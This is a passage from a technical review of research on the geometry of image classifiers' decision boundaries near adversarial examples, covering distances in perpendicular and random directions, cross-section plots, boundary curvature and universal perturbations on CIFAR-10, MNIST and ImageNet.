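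Paiton and colleagues search in the same order, but follow the network's actual boundary instead of an approximation around the image. They find the shortest perturbation $r_1$ that reaches the boundary, then the shortest perturbation $r_2$ that does so at a right angle to $r_1$, and so on. Step $k$ solves the problem

$$\min \lVert r_k \rVert_2 \quad\text{such that } x + r_k \text{ reaches a wrong class and } r_k \cdot r_j = 0 \text{ for all } j < k,$$

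with every pixel value of $x + r_k$ between 0 and 1. Because the search itself respects the pixel limits, there is no need for clipping afterwards.

Under these rules, a linear classifier with ten classes gives at most nine directions. Its label depends on the nine differences between the correct class's score and each wrong class's score. Each difference changes along a single direction and stays constant perpendicular to it. Once the search has covered these nine directions, moving any distance perpendicular to all of them leaves the differences, and therefore the label, unchanged.

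The limit of nine also holds for some curved boundaries. If the region of a wrong class is convex, like a ball, it lies behind the flat plane that touches it at the point nearest the image. No direction perpendicular to the shortest route can reach it, so the class adds only one direction. There can be more than nine only if the region of at least one wrong class bends around the image or consists of several pieces.

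On CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular directions for every one of 100 test images, ten from each class, and then stopped the search. They used two designs of network, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and for each design they compared a naturally trained network with an adversarially trained one. The table shows how many of the images had their first and their tenth direction within a given length, for ResNet-50. (The percentages follow from the accuracies that they report for each direction, divided by the accuracy without an attack.)

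| Length | Natural training, first direction | Natural training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

For the naturally trained network, the boundary lies within a distance of 0.25 in ten perpendicular directions for about nine in ten images. Spread evenly over the whole image, a change of that length shifts each colour value by little more than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. This could not happen if the boundary came close only at a single thin spike.

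Adversarial training moves the boundary away in all these directions, but by less in the first than in the others. For the adversarially trained network, the boundary lies within a length of 0.5 in a first direction for 28% of the images, and in a second for only 7%. One would expect such a gap if the boundary were closer to a flat plane. At lengths above 1, some of this network's perturbed images start to look ambiguous to people, so the last row of the table may include images that are not strictly adversarial examples.

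The network's design affected the lengths much less than its training did. The two naturally trained networks gave nearly the same lengths. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet resists attacks better, and its boundary was somewhat further away.

The fifty directions around an image lead into more than one wrong class. Paiton and colleagues measured the variety of wrong labels by their entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same label and rises as the labels become more numerous and more evenly spread. For the naturally trained ResNet-50, the average entropy for each of the ten classes ranged from 1.0 for cars to 1.8 for trucks, equivalent to at least two equally common wrong labels. Fifty near directions therefore show that errors as a whole are close on many sides, but not that a single wrong class forms a region that wide.

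The results on MNIST are less clear. For more than 95% of 500 test digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Paiton and colleagues limited some of their distance measurements to digits with at least eight directions, a number that a linear classifier could also reach. Later directions also need much longer perturbations to reach the boundary. With perturbations of length 2, the naturally trained network labelled 1.8% of the digits correctly along the first direction and 93.6% along the tenth.

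They also noticed that most adversarial digits lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the edge of the box of permitted pixel values. This is partly because MNIST images are mostly pure black, which already puts them at the edge of the box. Still, it leaves little room for broad regions of permitted adversarial images near an MNIST digit, at least in these subspaces.

### Looking between the directions

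Fifty perpendicular directions could still lead to fifty separate pockets, so ruling this out requires measuring the distance to the boundary in directions between them. Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by the directions they had found for an image, and measured the distance along each. In 50 dimensions, a random direction typically makes an angle of 70 degrees with even the closest of the fifty axes, and fewer than one in a million comes within 45 degrees of any axis. If each near stretch of boundary were a small pocket around its own axis, random directions would pass between the pockets.

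On CIFAR-10, the distances grew smoothly and slowly as Paiton and colleagues added dimensions to the subspace. Slow growth alone does not show what shape the boundary has, because even with a flat boundary the typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions. For comparison, the next table gives the median distance to boundaries with simple shapes, along the random directions that cross them, assuming that the nearest point of the boundary is at distance $D$. These values are calculated from geometry and do not come from Paiton and colleagues.

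| Shape of the boundary in a 50-dimensional subspace | Typical distance | Directions that never cross |
|---|---|---|
| A flat plane | about $10D$ | half |
| A box around the image, with walls at distance $D$ on every axis | about $3D$ | none |
| A ball around the image | $D$ | none |

To check that 100 draws were enough, Paiton and colleagues repeated the 100 draws ten times for one CIFAR-10 image in its 50-dimensional subspace. The average distance was 0.0933, and the ten averages had a standard deviation of 0.0007. If this boundary were flat, its nearest point would be about 0.009 from the image, a change of less than a twentieth of a step per colour value.

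The close agreement between the ten averages is more informative. Averages of 100 draws can agree this closely only if the individual distances vary by only 7% or 8%. Distances to the walls of a box would vary roughly twice as much, and distances to a flat plane would vary so widely that their average would never converge. The boundary around this image must therefore be nearly spherical within the subspace. There, it is the correct class that occupies a small pocket, surrounded by wrong classes.

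But this is only one image, and others seem less regular. In a similar check on 100 images, the running average was still changing by 0.004 on average at the end of the 100 draws, several times the variation for the single image.

Paiton and colleagues also left out of their distance measurements any direction in which the boundary lay outside the permitted range of pixel values. For the naturally trained network on CIFAR-10, this removed up to 60% of the directions, and on MNIST about 90% in subspaces of just six dimensions. If the boundary were flat, this rule would remove the directions that never cross it, which are at least half of the total, and many that cross it far away. The remaining directions would then make the boundary look closer, and more like a closed shape, than it is.

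An image with patches of pure black or white can lose most of its directions even where the boundary is very close, because a single pixel value below 0 or above 1 puts a point out of range. Losing many directions therefore does not prove that the boundary is flat or distant. Separating the two explanations would require the distances of the dropped points. The MNIST averages describe about a tenth of the directions and give little information about the rest.

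As with any attack, the distances are also only upper limits. The true distances can only be shorter, so the finding that the boundary is near in fifty directions still holds, but shorter distances could change the comparison with the three shapes. For example, if the true nearest point were three times closer than the one the search found, a box would look like a ball.

Fifty directions make up less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and only about 13% of the length of a random perturbation lies in a subspace of that size. Suppose the boundary were a sphere of radius $D$ around the image within the subspace, and the other 3,022 dimensions had no influence on the label. Random noise of length $10D$ would then move the image about $1.3D$ within the subspace and almost always change the label.

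Sutton and colleagues tested each CIFAR-10 image with 2,000 draws of noise of that size, and for about six in ten images the label never changed. Their network had only two classes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the ball-like shape is confined to the chosen subspace and that moving along the remaining dimensions tends to take the image away from the boundary.

### Attacks confined to a random subspace

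Searching for the nearest boundary selects exceptional subspaces. To study typical ones, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues restricted each attack to a random subspace, drawn anew for each image (*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, 2023). They tested a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet, on which they attacked 10,000 images. Some subspaces let the attack change only randomly chosen pixel values, and others were spanned by random perpendicular directions.

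For a subspace with $m$ of the $n$ input dimensions, the success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity,

$$\varepsilon\,(m/n)^{1/q}.$$

The exponent depends on how the perturbation is measured. For Euclidean length, $q$ is 2, which matches the square-root rule that Fawzi and colleagues found for distances in random subspaces. For the maximum norm, $q$ is 1, so an attacker who can use only 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation 100 times as large as an attacker who can use all of them, compared with 10 times for Euclidean length. On ImageNet, the success rate dropped markedly only when the attacker could use less than about 10% of the dimensions.

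Godfrey and colleagues derived the same rule for a linear classifier with two classes. Under the maximum norm, an attacker can shift the score by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights of the available pixels, so with 1% of the pixels the maximum shift is about 1% as large. Under the Euclidean norm, the maximum shift is $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it grows roughly with the square root of the number of available pixels.

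Godfrey and colleagues see the close fit as support for the near-linearity explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. The fit shows that the boundary behaves like a flat one on average, but it would probably be about as close if the boundary bent strongly along a few dozen special directions, since a random subspace is nearly perpendicular to any small set of directions. In a random 50-dimensional subspace around a CIFAR-10 image, the nearest point of a flat boundary is about eight times as far away as the nearest point in the full space. The subspaces that Paiton's group found contain the shortest route to the boundary and 49 other directions in which the distance to it is moderate. So the boundary can look flat in random subspaces and still wrap around the image in selected ones.

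In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) worked out what makes a subspace useful to an attacker when the classifier has two classes. Their analysis uses $\alpha$, the proportion of the gradient's length that lies within the subspace. It also uses the image's margin, which is its score divided by the gradient's length. For a flat boundary, the margin is the image's distance to the boundary.

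If the gradient changes little near the images, perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ within the subspace can fool the classifier on nearly every image with a margin below about $\alpha\varepsilon$. The exceptions are images for which the subspace contains less of the gradient or the gradient is very small. A random subspace has an $\alpha$ of about $\sqrt{m/n}$, which gives the same square-root rule.

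Suppose a linear classifier splits normally distributed inputs with 10,000 dimensions in half. A typical input has length 100. An attacker limited to a random 100-dimensional subspace can still change the label of about 68% of the inputs with perturbations of length 10. Dohmatob and colleagues also cite SimBA, a practical attack that alters as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of about 150,000 in an ImageNet photograph and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

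A subspace is more useful for finding adversarial examples than a random one if the gradients of many images point partly along it. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell the digit 0 from the digit 8 and found that the gradients at 1,000 examples shared one dominant direction. Moving new digits along that direction fooled the network at a rate that rose quickly with the allowed size of the perturbation. This is hard to reconcile with adversarial examples lying in pockets scattered independently around each image, because we would not then expect the same direction to cause errors from so many starting points. The measured success rates were always above the guaranteed minimum, but the proof covers trained networks only in the special case of two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values.

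In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) offer a reason to expect the boundary to be near in many directions. If the images in a dataset lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, most of the mutually perpendicular directions in that space lead off the surface. The classifier can then learn from the training images how labels change along the surface, but not how far away the boundary should be in the other directions. They found that classifiers became more vulnerable as the number of directions off the surface increased.

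## Drawing cross-sections of the decision regions

Measuring the distance to the boundary in separate directions doesn't show what lies between those directions or beyond the first crossing. Cross-sections along a line or plane show some of that space, but the result depends heavily on which line or plane researchers choose. The boundary can pass close to an image in one plane and not appear at all in another plane through the same image.

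### Cutting a plane through input space

To cut a plane through an image $x$, researchers choose two perpendicular directions, $u_1$ and $u_2$, each of length 1. They then run the network on a grid of inputs of the form

$$x + a_1u_1 + a_2u_2$$

and colour each point $(a_1, a_2)$ of the picture by the label the network gives there. A cut along a line uses only one direction.

The directions can come from the gradient, one or two attacks, or a random number generator. Three images also determine a plane, with one serving as $x$ and its differences from the other two giving the directions. These differences are rarely perpendicular, but subtracting the part of the second that points along the first makes them so. Drawing two directions at right angles when they are 60 degrees apart makes a round region look like an ellipse 1.7 times as long as it is wide.

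Every point in a cut corresponds to exactly one input, and the distances between points match the distances between those inputs. A projection instead flattens the whole space onto a plane, so inputs with different labels can land on the same spot, and the distances between inputs change.

Paiton and colleagues, who list these faults of projections, give Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, as an example. That paper does call its pictures projections, but its formula evaluates the network at points in a plane, so they are true cuts. (Its first author is not the Yu whose group described pockets around natural images.)

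### Labels and scores along lines

Goodfellow and colleagues drew one of the earliest cross-sections by moving a handwritten 4 along the fast-gradient-sign direction and plotting the scores of all ten classes. The scores changed nearly linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes. If the adversarial region were a small pocket, the label would have soon changed back. However, a single line doesn't show how wide the region is to either side.

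In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) started from both ordinary and adversarial images and moved forwards and backwards along random perpendicular directions, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 784 for MNIST. They recorded how far they could go each way before the label changed, and what the new label was.

They compared adversarial images from several attacks. One attack searched for the shortest successful perturbation, so its images lay just past the boundary. From a typical image of this kind, a small step in almost any direction led back to the original class. If the boundary were flat, only about half of the directions would lead back.

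A second result suggests that the boundary is not flat there. He and colleagues tested a defence that classifies 100 noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. It gave the correct label for 71% of these adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 95% on MNIST. If the boundary were flat, at least half of the copies of an image past it would keep the wrong label, and the vote would rarely be correct. The wrong class must therefore usually take up less than half of the space around the point where the attack enters it. Even a slight bend can change the vote on CIFAR-10, because the noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.012 in the direction of the boundary.

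The wrong class's region is wider a little further past the boundary. OptMargin, an attack designed by He and colleagues, looks for an adversarial image that keeps a wrong label when shifted in any of 19 random perpendicular directions. The vote labelled only 5% of these images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 1% on MNIST. The table converts their average perturbations to $\ell_2$ lengths. The last column shows how much further OptMargin would have to go than the shortest attack if the boundary were flat.

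| Dataset | Shortest attack | OptMargin | Extra length | Extra length, flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural training | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, natural training | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.55 |

On CIFAR-10 the random shifts had a length of 1.74, far more than the perturbations themselves, and OptMargin went close to the distance past the boundary that a flat boundary would require. The misclassified region therefore extends far sideways in random directions. On MNIST OptMargin went about four times as far past the boundary as a flat one would require. This fits Tabacof and Valle's finding that the boundary of a convolutional MNIST network leaves the wrong class less room, although OptMargin may also have gone further than necessary.

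Even the OptMargin images were less stable in random directions than ordinary images. A separate network given only the distances and the neighbouring classes distinguished the two with 90.4% accuracy on MNIST. The wrong-class region around an adversarial image can therefore be broad and still differ in shape from the region around an ordinary image.

He et al. checked the label along these lines only every 0.56 units of $\ell_2$ length on MNIST and every 0.43 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 step is more than twice the average perturbation of the attack with the smallest perturbations, so the search could have missed thin regions of other classes. On MNIST, the clipping that Paiton et al. criticised also changed the directions of the lines.

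### Planes around an image

Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, plotted cross-sections with the fast-gradient-sign direction as one axis and a random perpendicular direction as the other. In most of their plots, wrong labels filled roughly half of the plane, bounded by a nearly straight edge.

Yu, Liu and colleagues compared planes of this kind with planes spanned by random directions. They coloured each point by the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class. In the random plane, the boundary was far from the image. They then replaced one axis with an attack direction, using three attacks with different aims. Moving along each attack direction crossed the boundary after changing the pixel values by at most one step on the 0 to 255 scale, and large misclassified areas lay beyond it. The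 colouring does not distinguish between the wrong classes, so such an area may consist of several adjacent regions.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, reproduces cross-sections along four planes through one image. The boundary is strongly curved in two of them, flat in the third, and very far from the image in the fourth, which uses two random directions.

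A single flat boundary can explain the difference between attack planes and random planes. Suppose that the boundary lies at distance $D$ from the image and that $\nu$ is the direction of the shortest route to it. The boundary then appears in the picture as a straight line, at a distance from the image of

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{(u_1\cdot\nu)^2+(u_2\cdot\nu)^2}}.$$

The denominator is the share of the shortest route that lies within the plane. It equals 1 if the plane contains the whole route and is close to zero for almost every random plane. The next table gives the result for a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 0.1 from a flat boundary. The second row assumes that the gradient's components follow a normal distribution.

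| Axes of the plane | Distance to the boundary in the picture |
|---|---|
| Shortest route and any perpendicular direction | 0.1 |
| Fast-gradient-sign direction and a random direction | about 0.125 |
| Two random directions | typically 4.7 |

In the first two planes, the wrong class covers everything beyond the line, so it appears as a broad half-plane close to the image. If the picture extends one unit from the image in every direction, only about one random plane in five million would show the boundary. The same half of input space can therefore fill much of the picture or be missing from it, depending on the axes.

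Attack planes can also make a thin region look wide. Random noise would almost never enter the 45-degree cone, but in any plane that contains its axis, the cone appears as a right-angled wedge covering a quarter of the directions from the tip.

The plots by Warde-Farley and Goodfellow are evidence against a cone that narrow, because they show roughly a half-plane rather than a wedge. But neither these plots nor attacks confined to random subspaces would reveal sharp bends in a few dozen special directions.

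Drawing on a grid adds another source of error because small patches can fall between the grid points. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) avoids this error. In many networks, the plane divides into a large number of polygons, and the scores are exactly linear within each one. SplineCam computes these polygons and the straight pieces of boundary inside them without sampling.

The choice of plane remains a problem even when the drawing is exact. Paiton and colleagues point out that Humayun's group picked its planes by hand. They also note that earlier studies, including *Visualizations of Decision Regions in the Presence of Adversarial Examples* (Swirszcz, O'Donoghue and Kohli, 2019), examined only one or two dimensions of the boundary at a time.

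Paiton and colleagues chose their planes using measured distances to the decision boundary. Each plane contained one of the perpendicular axes from their search for near directions, drawn horizontally, and the farthest boundary point they had sampled between the axes. They ranked the planes by dividing the distance to that point by the largest distance to the boundary along any axis. A ratio of 2 means that the boundary is twice as far away at that point as it is along the axis where it is farthest.

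In some of these planes, the boundary receded smoothly from one direction to the next. Less often, it extended much further between the axes. The ratios were consistently smaller for the adversarially trained network, so its boundary distances varied less within each subspace.

Each plane contains the farthest boundary point found, so it is more likely to show any gaps between near stretches of boundary. Smooth boundaries in these planes are therefore better evidence against separate pockets than smooth boundaries in planes chosen to contain the nearest points. However, the sample left out boundary points beyond the permitted pixel values, and the farthest points may have been among them.

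A boundary point can be distant even when there is no gap between two pockets. Suppose a flat boundary crosses two perpendicular axes, each at distance 1 from the image. Halfway between the axes, the boundary is closer, at distance 0.71. The direction halfway between one axis and the reverse of the other runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. Two pockets would instead put the boundary near on both axes and far away between them. The ratio is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at where the distant point lies.

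### Confident errors beyond the boundary

An attack that continues past the boundary usually reaches inputs to which the network assigns the wrong label with near-total confidence. Walter, Adilova and colleagues followed attacks on four network designs for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, in *The Uncanny Valley* (2024). The attacks took ten steps and could change each colour value by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

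At each step they measured the loss and its relative sharpness, which describes how strongly the loss curves when the weights of the network's last layer change. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising before levelling off. They named these flat areas "uncanny valleys" because the label stayed wrong there, although researchers often associate flatness with reliable predictions.

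The formula for relative sharpness explains the fall:

$$\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2\,\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,\sum_i \phi_i^2.$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights of the last layer, $\phi_i$ for its inputs, and $p_j$ for the probability the network gives to class $j$. With two classes, the sum over $j$ is 0.5 on the boundary, where both probabilities are one half. It drops to 0.02 when the network is 99% certain and to 0.0002 when it is 99.99% certain, whether or not it is right. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, gives this explanation and identifies the peak in sharpness with the decision boundary.

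The 2025 paper describes the areas of confident error as both large and flat, but relative sharpness does not measure their size in input space. In one experiment, Walter and colleagues made networks flatter by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant of up to 50. If this multiplies every score by the same constant, the highest score remains the highest, so every decision region stays the same. Yet the sharpness away from the boundary can fall almost to zero.

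Yu, Liu and colleagues found that the flatness of the loss around a network's weights was a poor guide to its flatness around an input image. They compared two ResNets that each labelled about 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under attack, the naturally trained network labelled none correctly, while the adversarially trained one labelled 44.71% correctly. The loss looked similarly flat for both networks as the weights varied, but as the image varied, it rose steeply on all sides only for the naturally trained one.

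The attack's path is better evidence for a broad region, because inputs along it stayed misclassified after it crossed the boundary. This would be unlikely if the attack had entered a pocket much smaller than its steps. But each attack moved to increase the loss, so it followed the directions in which an error was most likely to persist. Neither paper measured how far the region extends to the sides of the path.

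Adversarial training moved these flat areas further from the image. Walter and colleagues trained networks against perturbations of 1 to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. In the most strongly trained networks, attacks of up to 12 steps no longer reached a flat area, but attacks of up to 24 did. The effect was weaker in attacks on three language models, where the attacker has to change discrete pieces of text instead of moving gradually through input space.

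### What a cut can prove

If a path of one colour joins two points in a cross-section, the points are also connected in the full space, because every point on the path is an actual input. On a sampled grid, this assumes that the label does not change between neighbouring grid points. If one colour stands for several wrong classes, every point on the path is an error, but the wrong class may change along the way.

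Patches that look separate in a cross-section may be joined outside the plane. Suppose a region is shaped like a ring, with a tube of radius 1 around a circle of radius 3. A vertical plane through the centre cuts the ring into two discs with a gap of 4 between them, but a path of length 9.4 inside the ring connects their centres. A horizontal plane through the same ring shows a band surrounding a disc of another class. One can leave that disc by moving up or down without crossing the ring, although the disc looks enclosed in the picture.

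A plane through the ring leaves out only one dimension, but a plane through the CIFAR-10 space leaves out 3,070, and patches could join along any of them. Drawing more planes may reveal a connection but can't rule one out. Searching for a path between the patches is more useful because the path can leave the plane.

Random cuts can still show what happens in typical directions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, faced a similar problem with the weights of language models. Random changes up to a certain size left test results intact, while a small change in the worst direction ruined them. For one model and one safety test, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random changes of a given size had no effect.

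Testing 44 random directions and finding no effect in any of them is enough to conclude that the boundary is far away in most directions. But up to one direction in ten could still lead to a nearby boundary, and such directions are far rarer than that. Random cuts through input space therefore cannot show that the boundary is far away in every direction.

### What to report with a picture

To let readers judge a cross-section, researchers should report:

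- how they chose the image and the plane, how many planes they examined, and whether the published ones are typical or extreme
- where each axis comes from, whether the axes are perpendicular, and what angle the plane makes with the shortest known route to the boundary
- the scale and range of both axes, in the same measure of distance
- the spacing of the grid, or the method of exact calculation
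- which points lie outside the permitted pixel values, and whether they clipped them, since clipping moves inputs out of the plane and the picture is then no longer a true cut
- whether each wrong class has its own colour
- how they trained the network

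## Measuring the curvature of the boundary

A cross-section shows how the boundary bends in one plane, but in the CIFAR-10 space it can bend in 3,071 perpendicular directions at every point, each with its own curvature. In naturally trained networks, the boundary near ordinary images is almost flat in most of these directions and strongly curved in a few. On average it appears to bend slightly toward the image, so the wrong class bulges a little where an attack enters it.

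### Principal curvatures and how to compute them

At a point $z$ on the boundary, the normal is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and all directions perpendicular to the normal form the tangent plane. For a tangent direction $v$, the plane through $z$ that contains $v$ and the normal cuts the boundary along a curve. The boundary's curvature along $v$ is the curvature of this curve at $z$, which is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there. A straight line has curvature 0, and a circle of radius 2 has curvature 0.5.

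In $n$ dimensions, the tangent plane has $n-1$ dimensions. The first principal direction is the tangent direction with the highest curvature, and each later one has the highest curvature among the tangent directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The curvatures in these directions are the principal curvatures, and the average of all $n-1$ is the mean curvature.

Let $G = f_j - f_i$ be the score of the wrong class minus that of the correct class. (This is the $F$ of the first section with its sign reversed.) The gradient $\nabla G$ points straight across the boundary into the wrong class. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of $G$, which records how the gradient changes from place to place. For a tangent direction $v$ of length 1, the curvature is

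$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^T H v}{\lVert\nabla G\rVert}.$$

The formula follows from taking a short step of length $a$ from the boundary along the tangent direction $v$. $G$ has no first-order change in this direction, so it changes by about $\tfrac12 a^2\,v^T H v$. Returning to the boundary, where $G$ is zero, takes a step along the normal whose length is about this change divided by the slope $\lVert\nabla G\rVert$. The boundary therefore curves away from the tangent plane by about $\tfrac12\kappa a^2$, as a circle of radius $1/\kappa$ would.

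To get all the principal curvatures at once, one computes the eigenvalues of

$$\frac{P H P}{\lVert\nabla G\rVert}, \qquad P = I - \nu\nu^T,$$

where $\nu$ is the gradient scaled to length 1 and $P$ removes the part of a vector that points along it. This matrix has $n$ eigenvalues. One of them belongs to the normal, is always zero and is not a curvature.

A sphere is a simple check. If the correct class fills a ball of radius $R$ around the image, we can take $G(x) = \lVert x\rVert^2 - R^2$, with $x$ measured from the centre. Its Hessian is 2 in every direction and its gradient has length $2R$ on the sphere, so every principal curvature is $2/(2R) = 1/R$.

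### Which way is positive

With this choice of $G$, positive curvature means that the boundary wraps around the image, and negative curvature means that it bulges toward the image. Subtracting the scores in the other order would swap the signs. The sign matters because only positive curvature is limited at the boundary point nearest the image. If that point is at distance $D$, the boundary can't wrap around the image there with a radius smaller than $D$, since it would then come closer than $D$ somewhere else. Positive curvatures are therefore at most $1/D$, or 10 for an image 0.1 from the boundary. Negative curvatures have no limit, because a spike pointing at the image can be arbitrarily sharp.

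The main studies follow this convention, with some slips. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) draws positive curvature as the wrapping case, in which a sideways step reaches the boundary sooner. It prints one condition with the inequality reversed, but its proof uses the correct inequality. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) draws positive curvature the same way.

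*Classification regions of deep neural networks* is less consistent about the sign of the curvature. Its text says the mean curvature is negative near natural images. Its algorithm for detecting adversarial images subtracts the predicted class's score from the other class's, so a negative value means that the boundary bulges toward the image. But its table of results lists a positive mean curvature for 97% of natural images on one network and 94% on another. An earlier formula in the paper subtracts the scores in the opposite order. If the table uses that order, it describes the same shape as the text. The noise experiments of He and colleagues also point to a bulge toward the original image, because adding noise to a barely adversarial image usually returned most of the noisy copies to the correct class.

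Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward towards" the image, which could mean that it wraps around the image or bulges towards it. They also say that the nearest boundary point can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to that point, which is true only if positive means wrapping. Their general formula is consistent with that meaning, but their final calculation treats the boundary as a graph above coordinate axes, so the sign of the curvature depends on which side of the graph the image lies. The sign affects their statements about negative curvature but not their comparisons of how strongly boundaries bend.

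### A test on spheres

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for curvature are wrong. They tested their own method against a formula that Poole and colleagues used in 2016 for networks with random weights and another from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis. They applied all three to spheres in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions with radii of 0.1, 1 and 10. Every principal curvature of a sphere equals one divided by its radius, so they scored each method by its average error from that value. Their method had practically no error, unlike the other two.

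The errors listed for Poole's formula follow a simple pattern. In two dimensions with a radius of 0.1, the error is 5. In five dimensions with a radius of 1 it is 0.2, and in ten dimensions with a radius of 10 it is 0.01. All nine entries equal

$$\frac{1/R}{n}.$$

One would get this error by computing every curvature correctly and then counting the normal's zero eigenvalue as another curvature. That eigenvalue is off by $1/R$, and averaging over $n$ values divides the error by $n$. Poole's formula divides the projected Hessian by the length of the gradient, so it is correct if the normal is excluded. In 3,072 dimensions, including the normal would change the mean curvature by only 0.03%.

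The thesis formula has a more serious problem. Its printed projection uses the gradient without scaling it to length 1, so it generally does not remove the normal component. The curvatures along the tangent plane are still correct, but the value in the normal direction can be huge, which is why the listed errors reach 150,000. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* prints the same projection, but its results are unaffected if the code scaled the gradient.

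The derivation by Paiton and colleagues contains the projected-Hessian formula as an intermediate step. In the published version of their next step, which describes the boundary as a graph, one term has a mixed second derivative with the wrong index. The spheres could not reveal this error because their mixed derivatives are all zero. The term also vanishes if the last coordinate axis points along the gradient, and the method then reduces to the formula it was meant to correct. The older measurements therefore remain usable, as long as they were made with a scaled gradient or with the normal excluded.

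### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, the 2018 conference version of *Classification regions*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 images, they used an attack to find the nearest boundary point and computed all the principal curvatures there. Most were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and the distribution was skewed towards negative values.

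This explains why random cross-sections look so flat: the curvature along a random direction is close to the average over all 3,071.

The 2017 version used the negative average to detect adversarial images. Its detector estimates the mean curvature from random directions, without computing the principal curvatures one by one, and flags an image as adversarial if the estimate is positive. For LeNet, the sign correctly classified 97% of natural images and 96% of adversarial ones. On ImageNet, the detector was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet at the best threshold. The method also predicted the original labels of adversarial images, with 92% accuracy for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19.

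An attack that stops just past the boundary moves the image to the other side of the same stretch of boundary. The curvature changes sign because a surface that is convex from one side is concave from the other, so the change is not a separate property of adversarial images. The detector became less accurate when the perturbations were two or five times as long, as expected if it depends on the shape of the nearby boundary.

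### Curved directions that many images share

Fawzi and colleagues also collected the directions in which the boundary curves most near 100 training images, and extracted the 200 directions that these images had most in common. The boundary near new images also curved strongly along the leading directions in this set. Displayed as pictures, these directions look like small patches of stripes.

Random noise restricted to the 200 directions changed LeNet's labels much more often than noise perpendicular to them. The next table shows how much of the length of different perturbations lies in the space spanned by these directions.

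| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A random vector has a share of about $\sqrt{200/3072}$, or 0.25. Adversarial perturbations have more than twice that share, while the differences between real images have less than half of it. Attacks therefore use directions in which real images vary little.

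Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used shared curvature to explain universal perturbations, which are single perturbations that fool a network on most images. Suppose that the nearest boundary point is at distance $D$ and that the boundary wraps around the image there in a circle of radius $1/\kappa$. A step perpendicular to the shortest route then reaches the boundary at distance

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D}{\kappa} - D^2}.$$

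With a flat boundary it would never get there. With $D = 0.1$ and a curvature of 1, it gets there at 0.44, and with a curvature of 3, at 0.24. If the boundary wraps around many images along the same direction, one perturbation along it can fool the network on all of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a version of this for a shared subspace of $m$ dimensions. If every image is at distance 1 from the boundary and the curvature is at least $\kappa$ in most directions of the subspace, most images have their labels changed by some perturbation in it with a length of roughly

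$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}.$$

Researchers computed the directions in which the decision boundary has the highest average curvature near 100 CIFAR-10 images, then drew random vectors from the space these directions span. The vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool LeNet on most images, yet they fooled it on nearly 85% of new images. An earlier algorithm for universal perturbations needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a comparable success rate.

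Vectors drawn from the space of shortest routes to the boundary did less well. A flat boundary would produce this difference, at least with two classes, because a perturbation that moves some images toward the boundary moves others away. When the boundary curves around the image, a step in either direction can cross it.

The boundary has positive curvature along these shared directions, even though its average curvature over all directions is negative. Both can be true because the boundary can be shaped like a saddle, wrapping around the image in some directions and bulging toward it in others. Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative principal curvatures at every boundary point they examined.

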